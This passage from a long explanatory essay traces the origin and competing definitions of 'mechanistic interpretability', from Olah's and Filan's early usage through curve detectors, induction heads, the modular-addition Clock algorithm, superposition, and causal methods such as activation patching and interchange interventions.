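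One commenter had strong doubts, arguing that programmers often find it easier to rewrite someone else's code than to understand it, and that training doesn't optimise a network for readability. The commenter expected a system with human-level abilities to contain too many interacting modules for any team to follow, and thought that training for readability as well as ability would be much harder, perhaps impossible. Filan replied that he hoped there might be some fairly simple quantity that developers could add to the training objective to make networks easier to understand, but he had none to offer.

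In a later essay, *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, Filan called mechanistic transparency the type of transparency that excited him most. He wrote that the method should rely on a trusted algorithm rather than another machine-learning system.

Filan's aim was very close to Olah's, since both wanted to recover the algorithm inside a trained network. Filan described what an ideal tool would deliver, while Olah's group studied one image classifier, InceptionV1 (the GoogLeNet of the 2017 and 2018 articles), largely by hand. The group planned to go through the network's roughly 10,000 neurons one by one.

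There is some evidence that Olah influenced Filan. In January 2023 Filan added a note to his post saying that it had probably been influenced by Olah's early experiments on what became circuits, and by conversations with Olah about the difference between standard interpretability and the type called "mechanistic". He apologized for not having made the connection clear earlier.

This note is the best support for Olah's account from anyone else. It predates Olah's own posts by at least a year and suggests that Olah was already drawing the distinction in conversation by mid-2018, possibly with the same adjective. Still, it is weaker evidence than a record from 2018 would be, because the term was well known by 2023 and Filan's wording suggests that someone had reminded him of the conversations. In the original post, Filan had introduced "mechanistic transparency" as his own term.

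There is much less evidence of influence in the other direction. Olah's team thanked Filan in two articles, in one for comments on a draft, and cited a paper of his on modularity in a third. The acknowledgments and the citation all date from 2020 or later, and none of them concerns the name.

### The wording of the Circuits articles

By March 2020 Olah was at OpenAI. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the Circuits thread, a series of nine articles in the online journal Distill. All six authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation.

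*Zoom In* does not contain the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". The closest wording is in the author contributions, which state that Olah began trying to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" in 2018. In context, these words describe the start of Olah's own research, though Saphra and Wiegreffe quote them as the aim of the article. The passage shows that the work, if not the name, goes back to 2018. It also credits Nick Cammarata with greatly increasing the number of neurons that the team "understood mechanistically", so the team was already using the word "mechanistically".

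Other articles in the series show what the team meant by "mechanistic". *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) concerns neurons that respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. It first establishes what makes these neurons fire and then turns to the "mechanistic details" of how the network implements and uses them. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains that the team had split its work on curve-detecting neurons in a similar way, with one publication on the neurons' behaviour and another on how the network builds them. "Mechanistic" here contrasts with a description of when a neuron fires, which a researcher could give without looking at the network's weights.

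This contrast differs from the one in Olah's posts, and *Zoom In* draws a third. Olah and colleagues write that most interpretability research tries to give "simple explanations of an entire neural network's behavior". They propose to study single neurons and even single weights instead, and to spend thousands of hours on it if necessary. Saliency maps arguably fit their description of most research, because each one reduces a whole network's response to a single picture. But so do other methods, such as fitting a simple model that imitates the network, and the article does not single out saliency maps.

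*Zoom In* also argues mainly against a different group of sceptics, researchers who doubted that neurons track meaningful things such as ears or wheels and suspected that networks rely mostly on texture or on patterns people can't see. A better name for the research would make little difference to them. The paper offers them evidence, including seven arguments about curve detectors. One is that the team could set a curve detector's weights by hand and get much the same behaviour.

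Near the end, *Zoom In* echoes the attitude of Olah's colleague. Olah and colleagues describe a worry among interpretability researchers that others don't take them seriously and find their work too qualitative to be scientific. They answer with the history of the microscope, which they say languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published his drawings, including the first picture of a cell. They also quote Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the randomisation tests, who doubted that interpretability even had the right definitions. So *Zoom In* supports Olah's memory that the field had a poor reputation, but it doesn't blame saliency maps. Perhaps Olah and colleagues saw no point in attacking a popular method in an article meant to recruit collaborators, though this is a guess.

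The evidence for the goal is much better. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, mapping the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms was new to the circuits project. Olah described the goal in almost the same terms in 2024. They also treated weights, activations and attributions as different things to visualise and discussed how they differed, which is fairly close to the contrast with saliency maps.

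### Attribution in Olah's own work

Olah had not rejected all attribution. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* came out in March 2018, the year he began to study weights, and used attribution to hidden layers as one of its main tools.

*Visualizing Weights* (2021) builds directly on *Building Blocks*, applying largely the same tools to weights instead of activations. *Building Blocks* had pictured what a layer detects at each position in an image, and Voss and colleagues used the same technique to picture what a neuron's weights respond to at each position. For a neuron that detects cars, the pictures showed windows above wheels. *Building Blocks* had also used matrix factorisation to group neurons by their activations, and *Visualizing Weights* applied it to weights.

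The circuits researchers even used attribution to check their claims about single neurons. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a neuron that seemed to respond to curves. Many of the images that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been detecting clocks instead. To check, they multiplied each activation in the preceding layer by its weight to the neuron and generated images of what these contributions represented. The generated images showed curves, so the clocks had activated the neuron because of their round edges.

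Attribution is more reliable for a unit's value before the ReLU than in a saliency map of a deep network, because that value is a weighted sum of the preceding layer plus a bias. In the one-unit network at (6, 1), the inputs contribute 6 and −3 and the bias contributes −1, which add up to 2. No ReLU comes between the inputs and this sum, so the problems that thresholds caused for gradient times input do not arise. Attribution across many layers is not this simple, and researchers have to choose among methods that disagree.

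Olah's group avoided treating a saliency map as an explanation of what a network does. But it still used attribution over a single step, where the arithmetic is exact, as one of its tools for studying circuits.

### The first printed use

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that Olah coined the term and that its first public use was in the Circuits thread, which ran from March 2020 to April 2021. They don't say which article used it first, and the wording they quote from *Zoom In* includes "mechanistic" but not "interpretability". The thread's last two articles, *Branch Specialization* (2021) and Petrov, Voss and colleagues' *Weight Banding* (2021), don't contain the phrase either. If Saphra and Wiegreffe are right about the thread, the first printed use must be in one of the six articles in between, the last of which was *Visualizing Weights*. This dates it to between March 2020 and 4 February 2021.

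Olah may well have used the phrase in public before then. He had presented the ideas of *Zoom In* in a 2019 keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualisation for AI, and informally at several research institutes. He could plausibly have said the term two years or more before first using it in print.

The phrase was definitely in use by December 2021. By then, Olah and others from the circuits project had left OpenAI for Anthropic, where they started a new series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Its first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, contains what Saphra and Wiegreffe call the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, in terms of reverse engineering.

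| Date | Text | Nearest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2018 | Filan's post, announced by CHAI | "mechanistic transparency" |
| March 2020 | *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues | "mechanistic implementations of neurons" |
| January 2021 | *High-Low Frequency Detectors* | "mechanistic details" |
| February 2021 | *Visualizing Weights* | "mapping weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms" |
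| December 2021 | First paper of the Transformer Circuits Thread | "mechanistic interpretability", with a definition |

Filan's is the earliest dated use in the table of the adjective for this kind of research, but his 2023 note traces the term to Olah. It is therefore reasonable to credit Olah with the term, as Saphra and Wiegreffe do, and to treat 2018 as the likely date of its use in speech rather than in print. We have only Olah's word that he chose it because of saliency maps, though nothing in these texts contradicts him.

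Anthropic's reports used the phrase heavily, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit them with bringing it into the mainstream. But the new series was about transformers, the type of network behind large language models, rather than image classifiers. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the circuits approach new and important within computer vision, but NLP researchers were already studying the internals of their models. A name that meant "not saliency maps" did little to distinguish Anthropic's work from theirs.

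## The original goal: reading algorithms from weights

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the first paper in Anthropic's new series, gave the phrase a meaning that did not depend on saliency maps. It describes mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers", much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda later gave a definition that covers all neural networks, in which the field works from the learned weights to algorithms that people can understand.

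This standard is demanding because it requires researchers to state the procedure a network follows and identify the weights that carry out each step. The best argument that the goal makes sense is that researchers have come close to it in a few small cases.

### A trained network as a compiled program

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of numbers that a processor can execute. Olah (2023) explained in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural network developers choose a training objective and get parameters, with nothing like source code in between. Mechanistic interpretability is supposed to supply this missing source code.

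Olah had worked out the comparison in an essay of June 2022. The main parallels drawn by Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, are these:

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture, the layout of the units |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable, or a location in memory | Neuron, or a direction that represents a feature |

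The comparison helps with a problem that every kind of interpretability faces, the number of possible inputs. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰, and nobody can check what a network does with each. One way around this is to study toy networks with very few inputs. Another is to study a network's behaviour only near a single input, which is roughly how Olah characterises saliency maps. A reverse engineer instead studies a program's code, which is far shorter than a list of everything the program does. A network's weights are likewise a finite description of it, so a person who understood them would also know how the network treats inputs that nobody has tried.

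This is a stronger reason to study weights than the poor reputation of saliency maps, because it would hold even if every saliency map were accurate.

However, weights are meaningless on their own. A reader can't make much sense of `y = x + 5` without knowing what *x* and *y* stand for, or of the −3 in the one-unit network without knowing what the second input measures. Reverse engineers rarely have variable names, so they have to work out how the program divides its memory into variables and what each one represents. Someone studying a network likewise has to divide its activations into parts that make sense separately. Olah thinks this is arguably the central task. He compares feature visualisations to variable names, because they suggest what a neuron does without proving it, and compares the weights to the code itself.

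In the 2023 talk, he guessed that any interesting real network would be harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but he objected to treating "very hard" as "impossible".

### Curve detectors

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the fundamental units of networks, and they correspond to directions in activation space.
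2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

They called the last claim universality. They labelled all three claims speculative and compared them with the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann published in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

Their main example was a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover every orientation. The network builds them mostly from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. InceptionV1 applies the same detectors at every position in the image, so the connection between an early curve detector and a later one is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position.

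When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights in this grid form a curve, and the weights around them are slightly negative or zero. As an invented example, suppose five cells along the curve, one in each column, have a weight of 1 and the other 20 have a weight of −0.2. If the early detector fires at exactly those five positions, the later unit receives 5. If it fires at all five positions in a single column, only one of them lies on the curve, so the later unit receives 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2. The later unit therefore responds most strongly to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the curve, so they suppress the later unit. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the later unit.

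Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four are about what makes the neurons fire. Images generated to activate them show curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. Artificial curves activate them when the curves are near the expected orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly. If someone slowly rotates a photograph, one neuron stops firing as the neuron for the next orientation starts.

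The remaining arguments come from the circuit. One can read a method of detecting curves from the weights leading into the neurons. The units that use the neurons' output detect curved shapes, such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers rebuilt the detectors by hand, using a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. *Curve Circuits* finds that, on artificial curves, the hand-made neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

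This is good evidence that the researchers had understood the main idea of the circuit, since nobody could rebuild it from a wrong description. It is weaker evidence that their description was complete, because an approximate match on curves does not show how the original neurons respond to other images. The team also acknowledged that they did not understand the roles of many smaller weights. They could rule out that something else often or strongly activates the neurons, but not that something else sometimes does. The 5 × 5 grids also simplify the circuit slightly, because they multiply two successive steps together and ignore a ReLU between them.

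The approach also worked in later layers of InceptionV1. The network has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. Over several layers each pathway inhibits the other, and then both feed into neurons that respond to a dog head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced something so orderly, since a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts might have been enough to recognise a dog.

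### Induction heads

Transformers needed different methods. A transformer that models language reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. At each token's position it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list. Attention heads move information from one position to another. MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers, consist of ordinary neurons and process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues had made little progress with MLP layers, so they studied small models that had one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers.

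An attention head does two jobs that can be analysed separately. Its QK circuit determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, and its OV circuit determines how an attended token changes the logits. In a one-layer model, multiplying out the weights turns each circuit into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries, but the largest entries are often easy to interpret.

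The tables also show mistakes. Suppose a head attends from "in" and "at" back to "keep", and this raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". This helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the effect on the logits depends only on the attended token, "keep", so the head must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep in" and of "mind" after "keep at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights without having to wait for a model to produce one.

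With two layers, heads can work together, and the main result in the small models was what Elhage and colleagues call an induction head. It continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose the text so far is A B A, where A and B are any two tokens:

1. At B, a head in the first layer attends to the token before it and adds the information "the previous token was A" to B's residual stream.
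2. At the second A, a head in the second layer looks for an earlier position with the information "the previous token was A". This leads it to B.
3. The OV circuit of the second head copies the token that the head attends to, so it raises the logit of B.
4. The model predicts B, which completes ABAB.

If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing.

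The procedure doesn't depend on what A or B means, so it should work for any tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places.

Researchers already had pictures of attention patterns, and critics had objected to reading them as a measure of each token's importance. The pictures also leave out why a head attends to a token. An induction head attends from the second A to B because of the A before B, and only the first-layer head makes that possible. A picture would show only the attention to B, so someone might wrongly conclude that the head was responding to B itself. Elhage and colleagues say their work differed from the earlier studies mainly in its goal of an end-to-end account.

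They then checked the explanation in the weights. If it is right, the QK circuit, including the shift by one token, should match each token with itself, and the OV circuit should raise the logit of whichever token the head attends to. Both matrices should therefore map tokens roughly to themselves. To measure this, they used eigenvalues. If *M* is one of the matrices and a combination of tokens *v* satisfies

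$$Mv = \lambda v$$

with a positive number λ, then *M* strengthens exactly that combination. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues. In the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive.

This is strong evidence but not a proof. The matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the −1 in the corner means that the first token lowers its own score. Elhage and colleagues knew of such exceptions and did not claim that theirs was the best measure of copying.

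### Addition modulo 113

The most complete of the well-known explanations is of a transformer trained only to add whole numbers modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this model, which has one layer with a 512-neuron MLP. Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

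There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network was trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon memorized those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it rather suddenly began to get nearly all of the others right. This delayed jump in accuracy is called grokking.

The network had learned to turn addition into rotation. It places each number *n* on a circle, at the point with the coordinates

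$$\big(\cos(w_k n),\; \sin(w_k n)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The whole number *k* is a frequency. As *n* goes from 0 to 113, the point travels around the circle *k* times. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles, $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$, for which it uses identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

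$$\sin(\theta + \varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi$$

The attention and MLP layers compute these products. The last weight matrices then give each possible answer *c* a logit of about

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive numbers. A cosine has its maximum of 1 at zero, so every term reaches its peak when *c* is the right answer. The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With all five weighted equally, some scores for 60 + 70 are:

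| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The row for 25 shows why one frequency is not enough. At frequency 14, a step of 8 numbers covers 14 × 8 = 112 of the circle's 113 parts, almost a full turn, so 25 scores 0.998, nearly the same as 17. But frequencies 35 and 52 lower its total. No wrong answer scores well at all five frequencies. The best are 33 and 1, each 16 away from the right answer, and they reach only about half of its total.

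Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights in several ways. They took the matrix that leads from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits and rebuilt it from ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The part they could not rebuild had less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. They also looked at what the neurons supply to each wave. For the cosine at frequency 14 they found

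$$44.6\cos\theta\cos\varphi - 43.6\sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

which is the first trigonometric identity multiplied by about 44. Nobody had put the identity into the network.

They also altered the network to see whether it depended on these parts. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made its errors much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70 per cent, so whatever else the network computed was slightly harmful. When they removed the ten directions that the final matrix reads from the neurons, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving every answer the same probability.

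A saliency map for this network could show that both numbers matter, but that is true of any correct way of adding. The algorithm explains much more, including how the network learned. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in earlier versions of the network. They found that the rotation method had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new sums was still poor and the network seemed to be making no progress. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

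They were cautious about drawing conclusions about larger models. The analysis took a lot of manual work and covered a single circuit for a simple task.

### Different algorithms for the same task

Other researchers named this algorithm the Clock and soon found that networks can add modulo a number in other ways. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism. In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle instead of multiplying sines and cosines. For 60 and 70, the midpoint lies in the direction of 65, and twice 65 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that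 models without attention don't need the trigonometric identities.

This supports reading weights in one respect, since two networks can give the same correct answers by different methods, and someone who looks only at the answers will not notice the difference.

But it is a problem for universality. If a small difference in training changes the algorithm, an explanation of one network may be wrong about the next. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had used reverse engineering to test universality on other operations with a similar mathematical structure, such as combining permutations, and had proposed one general algorithm for both these operations and modular addition. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* (2025) notes that researchers found differences even within modular addition. One-layer transformers use only a few frequencies, while in one-layer networks made only of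 MLP neurons, the number of frequencies is about half the modulus, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113. The paper looks for a common algorithm at a more abstract level. Whether circuits are universal may therefore depend on how much detail the description includes.

Small transformers also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but earlier analyses found every frequency in their weights instead of a handful, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from looking for the waves that suit addition, when multiplication needs different ones.

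The reason is that multiplication turns into addition if one writes each number as a power. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3:

| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, one adds their exponents as powers of 3, 2 + 3 = 5, and looks up the fifth power of 3, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 − 7 = 5. The exponent is called a discrete logarithm. In terms of these exponents, the network's weights again contain only a few frequencies, and its neurons fall into clear groups.

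A network may look unreadable only because researchers have chosen the wrong coordinates, so failing to find an algorithm is weak evidence that none exists. In this case, mathematicians already knew the right coordinates, but no such theory exists for most of what a language model does.

### Units with several meanings

Curve detectors are convenient to study because each has one meaning. *Curve Detectors* expresses the hope that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, this would open a way to reverse-engineer networks completely. It also concedes that not every neuron is meaningful. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it does not seem to respond to some subtle property that cats and cars share. Researchers call such a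 neuron polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron with five meanings connects to a later neuron that also has five, through a weight of 0.8. The weight may be there because wheels are evidence of a car, but the same 0.8 applies when the first neuron fires for a cat's whiskers, and it contributes equally to all five meanings of the second neuron. That makes 5 × 5 = 25 possible connections between meanings, and we can't tell from the weight which of them the network uses. A chain of three such neurons would have 125 possible combinations.

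Olah and colleagues found that one layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects only cars, by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no separate car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, so the network itself seems to create neurons that respond to unrelated things. They call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, so later layers can usually distinguish the two.

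Five features can share two neurons in this way. If each neuron's activation is one coordinate of a plane, the features can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Let these be car, dog, boat, tree and lamp, in that order. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the activations extend in its direction. If the image shows only a car, with a strength of 1, the readings are:

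- car: 1
- dog and lamp: cos 72° ≈ 0.31
- boat and tree: cos 144° ≈ −0.81

When the image shows only a car, a bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU leaves 0.69 for the car and zero for the other features, which is the correct result. But if the image shows a car and a boat and no dog, the car and boat each get a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the dog gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the same bias and ReLU, only the dog feature is still active.

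Superposition therefore helps only when features rarely occur together. In his 2023 talk, Olah reported experiments with toy models that were consistent with this. When every feature was present all the time, the models stored only as many features as they had dimensions. As the features became rarer, the models stored more, up to five in two dimensions. He described a network with superposition as a larger, sparser network folded into a smaller one. On this view, the neurons people can observe are mixtures of the units they want to study.

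Olah said that superposition seems to be more common in transformers than in vision models, and that much of the field's success would depend on solving it. He warned that until then, a network could always contain behaviour that nobody had found. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to separate the superposed features.

Researchers don't agree on what they are trying to recover. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the feature a "central yet elusive" notion. Defining a feature as a property that people can name would exclude anything a network has learned that people have no concept for. Defining it as any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures, such as "car or cat". In his 2022 essay, Olah prefers to define features as the independent units that a network's activations can be divided into, but he admits that this is vague.

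### How much of a network researchers have explained

Without an agreed way to count features, it is hard to say what share of a network anyone has explained. Even the addition network has no single figure. The formula with five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits. For 433 of the network's 512 neurons (85 per cent), a simple formula with one frequency explains over 85 per cent of the variation in each neuron's activation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the formulas, the network's accuracy did not change.

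A high score of this kind could be very misleading for a large language model. Researchers often test an explanation by replacing part of a model with their account of it and measuring how much the predictions change. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of online notes, argues that such scores become less informative as models improve. Destroying 95 per cent of the circuits in GPT-2, an early language model, might change its predictions a great deal. In the much larger GPT-4, the remaining 5 per cent might still be enough to get the most common predictions roughly right. The numbers are guesses, but the argument is sound because most text is fairly easy to predict. An explanation can therefore score well and still leave out nearly everything that makes a large model worth studying.

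In 2021, Elhage and colleagues estimated what share of a standard transformer's parameters their methods could explain. They could not yet explain the MLP layers, which contain two thirds of the parameters, and many attention heads interact with those layers. They could therefore hope to explain less than a third, an upper limit they had not reached. They saw no "algorithmic mystery" left in their one-layer models without MLP layers, but compared understanding these models to understanding a huge database, which nobody can hold in their head.

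The InceptionV1 project covered more of its network but in less depth. According to Distill, one article sorted all the neurons in the first five layers into groups. This catalogue describes what the neurons respond to, but the detailed work on how the network builds them covered only a few families, such as the curve detectors.

The cleanest results still come from small networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (June 2026) treats modular addition as solved but modular multiplication as poorly understood until then, although both are simple operations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow. It lists "ambitious interpretability", the pursuit of complete understanding, as one of six research directions. Some researchers have given up on full reverse engineering for more limited aims.

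Researchers who still pursue this goal have tried to make the weights easier to read. In weight-sparse training, developers force most of a model's weights to be zero, so each unit has few connections to trace. However, this requires training a model specifically to be readable, and doesn't make the ordinary models people already use any easier to understand. In parameter decomposition, researchers take an ordinary trained network and try to split its weights into a sum of simpler parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. If that worked on a large model, they could study each part as a separate piece of the program without first deciding what every neuron means.

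## The causal definition: explanation by tested mechanisms

Under the causal definition, work is mechanistic only if it identifies causes among a network's internal parts. Researchers can do this without reading the network's weights. They change a value inside the network while it runs and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of others. In the one-unit network from the first example, the mechanism of *h* is $\max(0,\; x_1 - 3x_2 - 1)$ and the mechanism of *y* is 2*h*. An intervention overrides a mechanism, in the simplest case with a constant. Fixing *h* at 5 makes *y* 10 whatever the inputs are, but fixing *y* at 10 does not change *h*. Without interventions,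 the two values always rise and fall together, so their correlation cannot show which one causes the other.

Saphra and Wiegreffe cite psychological studies in which people preferred explanations that contain the causal mechanism behind an event. Neural networks suit causal experiments better than brains do, because researchers can observe and change every value. In one sense, the list of all a network's multiplications and additions is a full causal account of it. That list is far too long to explain anything, so the task is to find a shorter causal account that is still true.

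### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two inputs, a source and a base. The researcher takes an activation from the network's run on the source and inserts it in place of the corresponding activation while the network processes the base. Because the new value comes from a real input, it stays within the range the network actually produces, which an arbitrary constant might not.

Suppose a language model has to complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is Juana. The source could be the same text with Juana as the giver. If patching in one attention head's output from the source makes the model answer Kristi, that head influences the choice of name.

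Several research groups arrived at this kind of experiment and gave it different names. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces one line of work, which includes activation patching, path patching and causal tracing, to a 2020 study of gender bias in transformers. Researchers who work on causal abstraction call the same swap an interchange intervention.

Because a successful patch does not reveal what a location represents, researchers also need a hypothesis about the algorithm.

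### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains its method with a network that adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9, *a*, *b* and *c*. The hypothesis is that the network first computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*, so some location inside it should hold *a* + *b*.

The network returns 6 on the base input (1, 2, 3). The first two numbers of the source input (4, 5, 6) add up to 9. If the chosen location holds *a* + *b*, copying its activation from the source run into the base run should make the network add 9 and 3 and return 12.

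But a result of 12 proves little. Every number in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so a location that held *b* + *c* or *a* + *c* would also give 12. A different source, such as (4, 0, 9), tells these possibilities apart:

| What the location holds | Output after swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after swap from (4, 0, 9) | Share of all swaps that fit the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 7 | 100% |
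| *b* + *c* | 12 | 10 | 6.7% |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 | 6.7% |
| *a* alone | 9 | 9 | 10% |
| The full sum | 15 | 13 | 10% |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. There are 1,000 possible inputs, which makes a million combinations of base and source. The last column gives the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{swaps tested}}$$

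Researchers can't test every swap in a large language model, so they test a sample. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which swaps to include. Testing only the swap from (4, 5, 6) would give three of the five rows a perfect score.

Attribution gives a location in the network a single number for its contribution to the output. Geiger and colleagues accept that attribution measures causal effects, but they built a network in which integrated gradients could not distinguish two internal representations with different causal roles. The causal definition therefore separates mechanistic work from saliency maps only if it also requires a claim about internal parts and what they do.

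### Causal abstraction

If the location for *c* passes the same kind of test, the adding algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It omits most of the network's details, yet it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes. Geiger, Harding and Icard write the requirement as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network. The map ω gives the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. Running the altered network and translating the result must give the same outcome as running the altered algorithm directly.

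In the simplest version, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. Trained networks seldom have this structure. In one task, the network is given two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and another group of colleagues looked for this algorithm in a trained network and could not find separate groups of neurons for the two checks. They did find the checks after rotating the activation space, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of neurons. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by gradient descent from the results of many swaps.

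The 2021 paper also tested networks on a more realistic task, judging how pairs of sentences with words such as "every", "no" and "not" relate logically. A network based on the language model BERT got 88 per cent right, and an older recurrent network got 46 per cent. The swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the tree-shaped algorithm behind the data, but they revealed no such structure in the recurrent network. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the approach to Alpaca, a much larger language model.

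### A complete path from input to output

Some researchers want a tested explanation of the whole route from a model's input, through its internal representations, to its output. Testing only one step isn't enough, because the model may still reach the same answer by another route.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, this stricter definition excludes most early mechanistic interpretability, and few researchers have adopted it. In their example, induction heads, a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises that "ABABA" repeats a two-token pattern, and how attending to "B" leads it to predict "B".

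The objection is stronger for large models than for the small ones in which Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, they could follow the path from the tokens to the logits. The explanation of the network that adds modulo 113 also comes close to meeting the end-to-end requirement. The explanation of the curve detectors does not, because it stops in the middle of an image classifier. In practice, the requirement is easier to meet for small networks and simple tasks, and applying it would exclude some of the work that made the term "mechanistic interpretability" popular.

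### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions

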